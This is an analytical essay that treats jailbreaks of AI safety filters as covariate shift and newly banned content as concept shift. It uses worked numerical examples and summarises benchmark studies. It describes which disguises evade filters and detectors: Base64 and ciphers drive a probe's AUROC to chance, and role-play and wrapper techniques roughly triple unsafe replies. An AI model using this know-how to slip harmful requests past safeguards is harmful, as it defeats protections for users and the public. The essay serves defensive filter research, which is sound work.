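# Jailbreaks and newly recognized harms as types of distribution shift in AI safety filters

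## What safety filters learn and how their data can change

A safety filter is a classifier that labels each prompt to a language model, or each reply from it, as allowed or violating under a safety policy. It is separate from the model that answers the user. Companies and researchers also call it a guardrail, a guard model or a moderator. The policy may be a written document, or it may exist only in the examples that people have labelled.

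Filters fail after release for at least two reasons. A user may phrase a forbidden request in a form that was rare in the filter's training data, which is a common method of jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its safeguards would normally refuse). Or the policy may change, so that the filter keeps allowing content that is now prohibited. Statisticians have names for both kinds of change, but whether using these names helps people repair filters is an open question.

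The designer of a safety filter chooses what text it reads, and this choice affects how well it resists attack. An input filter reads the prompt before the main model answers, and an output filter reads the reply. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, used one of each. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could beat the pair by having the model write replies that look innocent without the prompt. They switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt together with the reply as it appears. Testers hired to break the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate.

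When a filter flags content, the system can refuse, cut the reply short, or send the request to a safer model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes rerouting flagged biology requests from the model Fable 5 to Opus 5, which has less biological capability.

Most filters learn their policy from labelled examples. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes this process in detail. The team wrote a policy with nine categories, among them violence, self-harm and copyright violation, and gathered 1.19 million labelled samples, about 41% of them prompts and the rest replies. Some samples came in pairs with similar wording, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a cake, so that the filter would not base the label on the word "make". Larger Qwen models voted on the labels, and the team checked the votes against a small set labelled by people.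 The balance of the data also affected the filter in a way the policy did not specify. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the filter let more borderline cases through.

Other filters learn from far less data. *TRACE* (2026) lists training sets ranging from 10,500 examples for Google's ShieldGemma to 1.91 million for PolyGuard. Guard models typically learn a fixed set of risk categories, as *SafePyramid* (2026) notes, so a category added later is not in their weights. A policy-conditioned filter avoids this problem by taking the policy text as input along with the content to judge. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which presents a filter of this kind, states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better.

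### From a score to a decision

Most filters produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. Suppose a filter scores four violating prompts at 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five allowed prompts at 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four violating prompts, so its true positive rate, the share of violating inputs that it flags, is 75%. It also flags one of the five allowed prompts, so its false positive rate, the share of allowed inputs that it flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to 0%, but the filter then misses a second violating prompt and the true positive rate falls to 50%.

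AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violating prompt scores above a randomly chosen allowed one. The violating prompt scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5.

Halving every score leaves the order of the prompts and the AUROC unchanged, but no prompt reaches 0.5 any more, so the filter flags nothing. A filter can therefore have a good AUROC on new data but no longer work at the threshold its owner chose.

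Real filters show a milder version of this gap between ranking and deciding. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the filter LLaDA-Guard ranked unsafe examples about as well as its competitors, but its scores were more usable at a fixed threshold. The overall difference was tiny, but LLaDA-Guard did substantially better than the rival filter WildGuard on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard was right on only 77% of these prompts.

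Thresholds differ enormously with the purpose. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tests a filter that reads a reply sentence by sentence and stops it once the score passes one half. It interrupted 95% of harmful replies and also 28.5% of harmless ones, at a setting meant for early interception and not for a strict limit on false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, tuned their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. (These are shares of all traffic, so not quite false positive rates, but presumably almost all of that traffic is harmless.)

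### Three ways for the data to change

Write x for the text that the filter receives and y for its right label under the policy in force. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting text x with label y, and it factorizes in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The first version combines how often each text turns up, p(x), with how likely that text is to be violating, p(y|x). The second combines how common violating content is, p(y), with what violating and allowed content look like, p(x|y). A filter is an estimate of p(y|x) learned from examples.

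Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. An older name is "dataset shift", from the 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) classifies the types of shift by which factor of the joint distribution changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays fixed. The term goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which considers surveys and designed experiments where the observed inputs (the covariates) are distributed differently from those in the whole population. In the wording that Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote, Shimodaira mentions only the change in the inputs. Later writers explicitly stated the condition that p(y|x) stays fixed.

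In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. Violating content becomes more or less common, but the mix of content within each class stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift.

In concept shift, p(y|x), the probability of a label given the text, changes, so the same text now has a different correct label. Some researchers regard it as the hardest of the three types of distribution shift.

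A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. A chatbot receives 10,000 prompts in the month that supplies its filter's training data. Of these, 8,800 are everyday requests, all allowed. The other 1,200 ask how to get into a locked account, 1,080 in English and 120 in Welsh. The policy allows help with one's own account but forbids help with someone else's, and a third of the questions in each language violate it. The filter catches 90% of the violating prompts in English but only 30% of those in Welsh, because it had few Welsh examples to learn from. Each cell in the table gives the total number of prompts, followed by the number that violate the policy.

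| | Training month | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 8,800 / 0 | 7,720 / 0 | 7,700 / 0 | 8,800 / 200 |
| Account questions, English | 1,080 / 360 | 1,080 / 360 | 2,070 / 1,440 | 1,080 / 360 |
| Account questions, Welsh | 120 / 40 | 1,200 / 400 | 230 / 160 | 120 / 40 |
| All prompts | 10,000 / 400 | 10,000 / 760 | 10,000 / 1,600 | 10,000 / 600 |
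| True positive rate | 84% | 58% | 84% | 56% |

In the covariate-shift column, the chatbot has become popular in Wales. Welsh account questions grow tenfold, a third of them are still violating, and the true positive rate drops from 84% to 58%, although the filter and the rule are unchanged. This shift would not have harmed a filter with the correct probability for every text, because p(y|x) has not changed. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) point out in *Shift Happens* that covariate shift hurts classifiers that fall short of that ideal. This filter was already bad at Welsh before the increase in Welsh traffic made the problem visible.

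The training month had at least some Welsh in it. The overlap condition, as stated in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022), requires that whatever is possible in use was also possible in training, even if with a very small probability. If the training distribution had no Welsh at all, the change would still satisfy the definition of covariate shift, but the training data could not show the right answers for Welsh prompts.

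The label-shift column shows a wave of abuse that quadruples the number of violating prompts. Their make-up is the same as before (nine in ten are in English), so the true positive rate stays at 84%, and the false positive rate would also stay the same. The number of misses still rises, from 64 to 256. The chance that an English account question is violating also rises, from a third to about 70%. The form of Bayes' theorem that Heiser and colleagues use gives this new figure by multiplying the old probability of each label by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Before rescaling, this gives 1/3 × 0.16/0.04 = 1.33 for violating and 2/3 × 0.84/0.96 = 0.58 for allowed, and 1.33 out of 1.92 is 70%. So p(y|x) has changed for this kind of prompt, although the policy and the right answer for each question have not.

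The last column has the same 10,000 texts as the training month. Two hundred of the everyday requests are for messages in the style of a named living person, which the old policy allowed and a new one forbids. The filter flags none of them. It catches the same 336 prompts as before, but now out of 600 that the policy forbids.

### Where the types overlap and the words collide

The three definitions in the table can overlap. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, describe a case in which the positive examples lie in one interval of numbers and the negative examples in another, with a gap between them. If the positives become more common, the distribution within each class, p(x|y), stays the same, so this is label shift. But p(x) changes while every number keeps its label, so it is also covariate shift. They remove the ambiguity by requiring covariate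 shift to change p(x|y) as well.

If x is the full text and a safety filter's policy is clear, every text has exactly one right label. Any rise in violating prompts with no other change is then both covariate shift and label shift. The label-shift column avoids this overlap only because it groups questions about one's own account with questions about other people's. Tasche notes that without labels on the new data, it is impossible to know in advance which of the two shifts has occurred, so a defender cannot tell from the traffic alone.

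Moreno-Torres and colleagues try to distinguish the types of shift by the direction of causation. In their scheme, covariate shift arises only where the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift arises only where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. A filter seems to fit the fraud case, because a reviewer reads the text and applies the rule. But if "violating" stands for a user's intent to do harm, the filter fits the disease case, because the intent produces the text.

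Their definition of concept shift is also narrower than the one above. For problems of the fraud type, they require p(x) to stay fixed. They exclude cases where p(x) and p(y|x) both change, which they consider rare and currently impossible to solve. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) see no reason to think such cases are rare, because moving every data point the same distance in one direction is enough to change both. The wider definition is more useful for filters because a policy and the traffic can easily change in the same month.

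Inconsistent terminology makes these distinctions harder to follow. Souza and colleagues explain that in research on data streams, "concept drift" commonly means any change in the data over time, including covariate shift. González and colleagues list other names for label shift, including "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift". Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one definition of covariate shift in the literature in which p(y|x) changes, although the term usually means that p(y|x) stays the same.

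Research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike the training data, classifies shifts in its own way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift from "semantic shift", which includes both concept shift and the arrival of new classes. A new class might be a kind of object that a vision system has no label for. A new category of harm is different, at least for a filter with two labels, because it moves some texts into the existing "violating" class.

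The word "shift" can mislead even on its own. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses it for changes in the scores that a filter outputs. Those scores depend only on the text, so a new rule about what counts as harmful would not change them if the traffic stayed the same.

The proposal examined here applies these definitions to the two filter failures. Obfuscation, which changes the form of a harmful request but is meant to keep what it asks for, would be covariate shift, because the right answer stays the same when the wording changes. A newly recognized harm would be concept shift, because the right answer can change for the same wording. According to the proposal, a defender who knows the type of shift should also know what to do about it.

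*Available Guardrails* (2026) gives some support for that last step. It studies systems that accept only cases where they are confident enough and abstain on the rest. After a label shift, an outdated system's precision (the share of accepted cases that it got right) fell to 0.753. Reweighting by the exact new label frequencies brought it back to 0.935, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of cases. When p(y|x) changed and p(x) did not, comparing old and new inputs provided no information for a correction. After a 5% change, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved the share of cases accepted. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system abstained on every case.

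None of those changes came from an adversary. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, writing about spam filtering and network intrusion, argued that an adversary who works around a classifier can introduce any type of dataset shift. If they are right, a defender cannot infer the type of shift just from knowing that an attack occurred.

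## Disguised harmful requests as covariate shift

Treating obfuscation as covariate shift depends on two premises. First, a safety policy labels a prompt by what it asks for, regardless of spelling, language or framing. Second, obfuscation changes the form of a harmful request but not what it asks for. If both hold, a disguised request violates the policy whenever the plain version does, and would have done so before anyone thought of the disguise. When attackers adopt a new disguise, the distribution of texts reaching the filter, p(x), changes, but the correct label for each possible text, given by p(y|x), stays the same.

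Computer vision has a standard example with the same structure. Hodge and colleagues describe a model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

The plain request and the disguised one are different values of x. Covariate shift only requires that each keeps its own label over time. The separate claim that they share a label comes from the premise about obfuscation.

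Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) start from this conclusion in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, which studies jailbreak detectors on chatbot prompts from 2023. They assume that p(x) and p(y) may change from month to month but that "the label of a given sample will not change over time". This keeps p(y|x) fixed, though their experiments do not test the assumption. They also split a malicious prompt into an exploit, the wording that gets past a model's safeguards, and a payload, the harmful instruction itself. This matches the distinction between form and request. New exploits keep appearing, and people can reuse each one with any payload. The paper calls the resulting change "concept drift", a looser term.

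*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) made a similar argument earlier, proposing "mismatched generalization" as one of two reasons why safety training fails. A language model learns its general abilities from a huge amount of text and learns to refuse from much less, so it can understand some prompts that it hasn't learned to refuse. The paper's clearest example was Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models of the time had probably learned Base64 in pretraining, but their safety training probably contained nothing so unnatural. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered Base64-encoded requests of a kind that they refused in plain English.

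The other failure Wei and colleagues proposed was "competing objectives", where a prompt sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. This applies less directly to a separate filter, which does not have to be helpful. Mismatched generalization applies readily, because a filter also learns from a limited set of labelled prompts. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise an attacker can use a disguise that the model understands and the safeguard does not.

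*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to combinations of attacks. Its hypothesis is that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because the combination is further from anything in safety training.

### The same request, plain and disguised

A tester can measure how much a request's form matters by sending it with and without a disguise. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did this in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* with 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. They ran about 12,000 public test prompts on twelve systems and kept those that at least two systems had answered unsafely, as a sign that the request was hazardous. Among these, they preferred prompts that most systems had handled safely, so that an attack had some safe behaviour to break. Two reviewers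 made the final choice. They then tested eight open-weight models on each prompt, both in its plain form and altered by known single-message jailbreak techniques.

Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for the hazards that models had handled most safely when requests were undisguised. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. It fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content, which had started with the highest rate.

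Individual models differed widely from these averages. The three smallest models gave about 21 percentage points more unsafe replies under attack. Three of the larger ones (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised prompts than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may not have understood the disguised prompts, that the automated judge may not have understood the replies, or that the models may have recognized the jailbreak technique and refused because of it. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

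The results by technique do not fit the covariate-shift account well. Encoding and small perturbations of the text are the purest changes of form, but they produced unsafe replies only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, not far above the overall rate for plain prompts. The rate was 35.7% for role-play and templates, and 32.8% for wrappers that put the request inside a structured format. Techniques that give the model a reason or a setting for answering seem to work better than those that only change how the request looks. Maple and colleagues note that the rates for encoding may be low partly because some models could not decode the prompt, and so gave harmless replies for reasons unrelated to safety.

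The absolute figures are also uncertain. On human-labelled replies, the automated judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies would produce an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even if every reply were safe. The labelled replies were presumably harder to judge than most, so the size of the error in the absolute figures is unknown.

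The benchmark tests whole systems, not filters alone. A system gives an unsafe reply only if its model interprets the disguised request correctly and complies with it. If a filter missed a disguised prompt but the model then misinterpreted it, the benchmark would record a safe outcome. The design also assumes that the disguise preserves the request, since the judge uses the plain prompt as context when assessing a reply to an obfuscated one. The results support the claim that the form of a request can change a system's behaviour a great deal when the harmful aim is the same.

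Maple and colleagues applied the jailbreak techniques only to harmful prompts, so a system that refused anything odd-looking would do well. They acknowledge that some developers may train systems to reject prompts that look like jailbreaks, even benign ones. Testers need to disguise harmless prompts too, to find out whether a system detects harm or only disguise.

### The type of shift depends on what the filter can read

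A filter does not decide from the text directly. It computes a representation, z = φ(x), and decides from that. Many texts can share one representation, and the chance that a prompt with representation z is violating is an average over all of them:

p(y|z) = the average of p(y|x) over every text x with φ(x) = z, weighted by how common each text is

For a representation z of the input x, p(y|z) is the average of p(y|x) over the inputs that map to z, weighted by p(x). When the traffic changes, the weights change, so p(y|z) can change even if every p(y|x) stays the same. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) used this formula in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* to show that the covariate shift assumption can hold for the raw inputs but fail for a representation of them.

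Suppose a filter cannot decode anything and represents every encoded prompt the same way, as "unreadable". In the training month, it receives 1,000 unreadable prompts. Most are harmless scraps of data, but 10 are harmful, so the right score for an unreadable prompt is 1%. Attackers then discover the weakness and send 500 encoded harmful requests on top of the usual 1,000 prompts. Now 510 of the 1,500 unreadable prompts, or 34%, are harmful.

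No prompt changed its label, so this is covariate shift when measured on the text. But the filter uses only the representation, and the same representation now has a different correct answer, which is the definition of concept shift. Moving the threshold does not help much, because the filter can only block all 1,500 unreadable prompts, including 990 allowed ones, or let all 510 harmful ones through.

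Something similar happens with real models. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a harmfulness score from the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They inserted a short learned probe at a fixed place in the model's input, measured the model's attention to it, and trained a classifier on those measurements to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. The classifier's AUROC was 0.985 on held-out ordinary prompts.

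They then encoded the prompts in three ways: Base64 and two simple letter-substitution ciphers. The result depended on which prompts they encoded.

| Prompts encoded | AUROC of the harmfulness score | AUROC of character entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | 0.513 |
| Harmful prompts only | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Harmful and safe prompts | 0.50 to 0.52 | not reported |

The score seems to separate harmful prompts from safe ones fairly well when only the harmful prompts are encoded, but it does no better than guessing when both classes are. The character entropy results in the last column of the table explain the difference. This measure of how evenly a text uses its characters involves no language model, yet it separated encoded harmful prompts from plain safe ones almost perfectly. A score can therefore reach a high AUROC in the one-sided test by detecting only the encoding,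 so a high AUROC there is no evidence that it can detect harm in encoded text.

Luo and colleagues repeated the two-sided test on Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi models and got mean AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.51. Five other kinds of score also gave AUROCs near 0.5 on two-sided Base64.

The two tests correspond to two versions of the "unreadable" group. A filter should block every unreadable prompt if only attackers encode their prompts, because all of those prompts are then harmful, but if everyone encodes their prompts, an unreadable one is no more suspicious than any other. The right response to the same representation therefore depends on who else uses the encoding, and it can change even when the policy does not.

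The experiment does not show why the classifier, which had learned only from plain prompts, failed on encoded ones. The model's internal features may no longer have contained the request, or they may have contained it in a form the classifier had never learned to use. More training would help only in the second case.

Milder disguises lowered the AUROC much less. When Luo and colleagues changed both classes, it was 0.987 for translation out of English and back, 0.858 for paraphrases, 0.802 for translation into Chinese and 0.778 for translation into French.

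*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) gives the best reply to the objection. It calls covariate shift "fragile" for the reason Johansson and colleagues gave, but proves exactly when a representation preserves it. A representation inherits covariate shift for every new distribution that the training data covers if and only if it is sufficient, meaning that p(y|z) equals p(y|x) in the training distribution. Someone who knew a sufficient representation would learn nothing more about y from also seeing the full text.

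Johansson and colleagues had stated a stricter condition, that the representation must be invertible, so that the text could be reconstructed from it. Few practical filters could meet this condition. Sufficiency is much weaker. It allows a filter to discard whether a request was in French or Base64, as long as it keeps the request's purpose. In the example above, a filter that decoded each prompt first would group the 500 new requests with the harmful requests it already recognized, and the correct score for each group of prompts would not change.

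A learned representation is rarely exactly sufficient. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on a classifier's extra error on the new data that accounts for both the information lost and the resulting mismatch in p(y|z). A nearly sufficient representation can therefore still be useful, although the mismatch is hard to measure without labels from the new traffic.

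With this reply, the classification still holds for texts, but that is less reassuring for a defender because most methods of detecting and correcting a shift work on features. The same attack is covariate shift for a filter that can detect the request behind the disguise and behaves like concept shift for a filter that cannot. To know which case applies, a defender has to study the filter as well as the attack.

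### Encodings that were never in the training data

Even if p(y|x) is fixed, a filter has to learn it from training data. An unfamiliar encoding may fail the overlap condition, as the Welsh prompts would have if the training distribution had contained no Welsh. No observation supports the statement that p(y|x) "has not changed" for a brand-new cipher, which is true only because the policy already covers requests in any form.

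Taken literally, the overlap condition fails for nearly all prompts, because few prompts longer than a line recur word for word. Johansson and colleagues note more generally that overlap becomes less likely as inputs gain dimensions. For jailbreaks, it is more useful to ask whether the training data contained anything the filter treats as similar. It usually did if the jailbreak is a paraphrase, but it may not have if the jailbreak uses a new cipher or an unusual combination of techniques.

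Johansson and colleagues give an artificial example of how badly a classifier can fail without overlap, and it adapts easily to filters. Suppose that in the training data every harmful request uses alarming words and every harmless one uses bland words. Two rules fit these data perfectly: "flag alarming words" and "flag harmful requests". After release, attackers phrase all their requests blandly, and the harmless requests come from novelists and worried parents who use alarming words. The first rule is now wrong every time, while the second is still always right. The defender cannot tell from unlabelled traffic which rule the filter has learned, because alarming and bland words may be exactly as common as before.

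A filter trained only on plain requests may still recognize disguised ones, because many filters are language models that read encoded and translated text in pretraining, even if none of it carried a safety label. If such a model gives the plain and disguised versions of a request similar representations, overlap holds for the representations even though it fails for the texts, and the labelled plain examples teach the filter about the disguised ones. The results of Luo and colleagues suggest that this works fairly well for paraphrase and translation but, at least for the scores they tested, not at all for encodings. Wei and colleagues had already warned against assuming too much generalization, since Base64-encoded requests still got through despite developers' claims that safety training generalized across languages.

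A defender can also create overlap by adding disguised examples, both harmful and harmless, to the training set. This works for disguises the defender knows about. But if combinations of familiar techniques still fall outside the training distribution, as *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* hypothesizes, the number of disguises to cover grows very quickly.

It is hard to get both overlap and a fixed rule. If the input is the raw text, the rule is fixed, but the training data has no examples of a new encoding. Grouping all encoded prompts as "unreadable" provides 1,000 examples from the training month, but the rule is no longer fixed. A good filter needs a representation coarse enough to place new disguises among familiar requests and fine enough to keep different requests apart. Johansson and colleagues criticize a popular family of methods that train a representation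 to make old and new data look alike. This encourages the representation to discard information, and the resulting harm to predictions on the new data can't be detected without new labels.

### When only the harmful traffic changes

Covariate shift allows any change in p(x). Jailbreaking seems to cause a narrower change, in which attackers reword harmful requests but people making allowed requests, such as for recipes, write them as before. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) make this narrower assumption in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, using email spammers and malware authors as examples. In the terms used here, they assume that p(x|allowed) stays fixed while p(x|violating) may change in any way, with no assumption about p(y|x).

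If this describes jailbreaks better, it is a reason to drop the covariate-shift label, because the narrower assumption can hold where covariate shift breaks down. Among the encoded prompts in the earlier example, the allowed ones stayed at 990 while the harmful ones went from 10 to 510. The chance that an unreadable prompt was harmful moved from 1% to 34%, so covariate shift failed for the representation. The allowed traffic looked the same as ever. This is true in general: if the allowed texts keep their distribution, so does anything a filter computes from them, however much information it discards. (Tasche notes that label shift survives a loss of information too.)

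If the allowed traffic has kept its usual volume and make-up, about 990 of the 1,500 unreadable prompts are the usual harmless ones and the other 510 are harmful. A defender who makes this assumption can therefore calculate the new figure of 34% without labeling any new prompts.

Hammoudeh and Lowd developed statistical methods that apply the same logic. One of them starts with labelled harmful examples and unlabelled old data, and estimates how likely each old item is to be harmless. It then trains a second classifier to distinguish this harmless material from the new traffic. The method does not require the old and new harmful prompts to overlap, but the defender must know or estimate the share of harmful content in both periods. It also cannot separate prompts that have the same representation. In the example, it would give the right percentage for unreadable prompts but could not identify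 which 510 to block.

One argument for covariate shift is that it allows both classes to change, and harmless traffic does change. Piet and colleagues say a realistic benchmark has to include this difficulty, since people ask for different things as they get used to what chatbots can do. If the 500 extra unreadable prompts had come from programmers who had started pasting in encoded files, the subtraction would have counted all of them as harmful. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that learning is impossible without further data or assumptions when both classes change arbitrarily, and they defend treating benign behaviour as fixed because it changes much more slowly than attacks do.

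That defence is stronger over short periods. In the first few days of a new jailbreak, treating the harmless class as fixed is a reasonable approximation and is more informative for the defender than covariate shift. It is much less plausible over the ten months that Piet and colleagues cover.

### Disguises that damage the request

The assumption that obfuscation preserves the request does not always hold. Translation can lose the meaning, an encoding can come out garbled, and an elaborate role-play can ask for something else. Wei and colleagues needed an "unclear" category for cases where the model did not understand the modified prompt or answered a different question, such as how to make a bath bomb. Maple and colleagues had to replace some attack prompts because the transformation was invalid or incomplete. When Luo and colleagues machine-translated prompts into Japanese, the translations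 resembled one another far more than the originals did. The AUROC fell to 0.228, so the score usually ranked safe prompts as more harmful than harmful ones. They treat this result as an artefact of the translation.

Jailbreaks can also make the answers worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. Accuracy dropped by up to 92%.

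Newer models lose much less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five biology benchmarks. More capable models lost less, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Performance still fell on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. The experiment provides evidence about how disguises affect answers but little about how they affect filters, because most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past current production classifiers.

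A worse answer is only indirect evidence that the request has changed. A mathematics problem is harder to solve when it must also be decoded, even though the problem itself is the same.

Disguising a harmful request can garble it so badly that it no longer asks for anything harmful, but this does not change p(y|x). The right label for the garbled prompt is "allowed", as it was before the attack. The damage only means that the disguised prompt's label can't be inferred from the plain prompt's label. The change is still covariate shift as long as the policy stays the same and the text determines what someone is asking for.

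Testers commonly give a disguised prompt the label of the original, which makes the measured true positive rate unreliable if the disguise garbles some requests. Suppose that a tester disguises 100 harmful requests and the filter flags 70 of them, for an apparent true positive rate of 70%. If 20 of the 30 unflagged prompts were too garbled to contain a request, the filter was right to let them pass. It caught 70 of 80 harmful requests, so its true positive rate was 87.5%. If the 20 garbled prompts were instead among the 70 that it flagged, they were false positives that the test counted as successes, and the true positive rate was 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

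Such errors should become less common as models get better at reading disguised text, but the same improvement helps attackers. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold for attacks that a model has to decode. Below it, the model fails to interpret the prompt and replies harmlessly. Above it, the attack succeeds unless safety training covers that form of attack. When a new model learns to read a disguise, its filter therefore has to be able to read it too.

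## Newly recognized harms as concept shift

A newly recognized harm counts as concept shift only if the right label changes for the same text. This can happen when a developer forbids something that users already do. People also use "new harm" for at least two other events that don't fit this definition. A new technology may make possible a request that nobody sent before, or a familiar kind of abuse may become so common that it attracts attention for the first time.

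One way to tell these events apart is to ask whether the reviewers who labelled last year's data would have flagged an input that violates today's policy. If they would have allowed it, the rule has changed, which is concept shift. If they would have flagged it, only the traffic has changed, and the next step is to look for similar inputs in last year's traffic. If there were almost none, the content is new, and this is covariate shift with little overlap, as with an unfamiliar cipher. If there were many, violating content has become more frequent, which is label shift as long as the mix of violating content has stayed the same.

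For example, suppose a ban on imitating living poets was introduced this year. Last year's reviewers would have allowed a poem in a living poet's style. They would have flagged a script for a scam call in a cloned voice, even if nobody asked for one then because voice cloning was still too poor. They would also have flagged phishing emails, which they saw every week and which now arrive three times as often.

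The reviewers in this test must apply last year's policy rather than their own opinions, and they may need the new technology explained to them. If half of them would have flagged the input, the old policy did not settle whether it was a violation, and a new rule against it raises the probability of "violating" from about 0.5 to 1. This is a milder form of concept shift, and a company may well call it a clarification.

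### The policy as a hidden variable

Let y_t(x) be 1 if the policy in force at time t forbids the text x, and 0 if it allows x. When the policy is clear, the probability that x is violating at time t is simply y_t(x). Suppose a filter learned from labels assigned at time s. The texts whose label has changed since then form the set

D = {x : y_s(x) ≠ y_t(x)}

Concept shift occurs if users send texts from D. A filter that learned the old policy perfectly is now wrong on exactly these texts, so its error rate equals D's share of the traffic. In the earlier example of messages in the style of a named living person, D made up 200 of the 10,000 prompts, which is 2% of the traffic but a third of the prompts that the new policy forbids.

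The policy is a hidden variable because the text being classified does not contain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from labelled examples. If the training data span a policy change, those labels can conflict. Suppose half of the labelled campaign speeches date from a time when the policy forbade them and half from a time when it allowed them. The best estimate of the probability that a new campaign speech is forbidden is then 0.5. This score looks like uncertainty about the speech, but it comes entirely from not knowing which policy applies. A policy-conditioned filter avoids this problem because it takes the policy as input.

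### Policy changes from 2025 and 2026

Concept shift can also occur when forbidden content becomes allowed, as happened with Anthropic's rules on political content. In June 2024, Anthropic prohibited users from promoting a particular candidate, party or issue, and from lobbying officials. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), users had complained that this limited legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, the company prohibited only political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters and campaigns. A reviewer would therefore have flagged an honest leaflet for a school board candidate in 2024 but allowed the same leaflet in October 2025.

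The rules loosened again on 12 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new versions and found that the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" was gone. The label for a leaflet tailored to each voter's profile therefore changed more than a year after the label for an ordinary leaflet, although other rules, such as those on privacy and deception, may still forbid some tailored leaflets.

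A filter that still enforced the 2024 policy would flag both leaflets, so its mistakes would be false positives. When a policy becomes stricter, an outdated filter misses violations instead. Developers are more likely to hear about the false positives, because people complain about restrictions that get in their way, as they did to Anthropic. People have no reason to report that the filter allowed their newly forbidden request.

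The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also made some labels stricter by forbidding "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". People could insult chatbots long before this rule, and a reviewer applying the 2025 policy would presumably have allowed such insults. The rule relabels little traffic, though. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as limiting the ban to extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Because the behavior must be "sustained", the label also applies to a whole conversation, so a filter that reads one message at a time may never receive an input whose label has changed.

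The new policy also covers the sources that search engines and AI systems use to answer questions. Users may not plant content there that misrepresents its origin, for example through a network of supposedly unrelated websites that all repeat the same claim. Before people used AI systems to look things up, there was little point in influencing them this way, so at least some requests for help with this are new.

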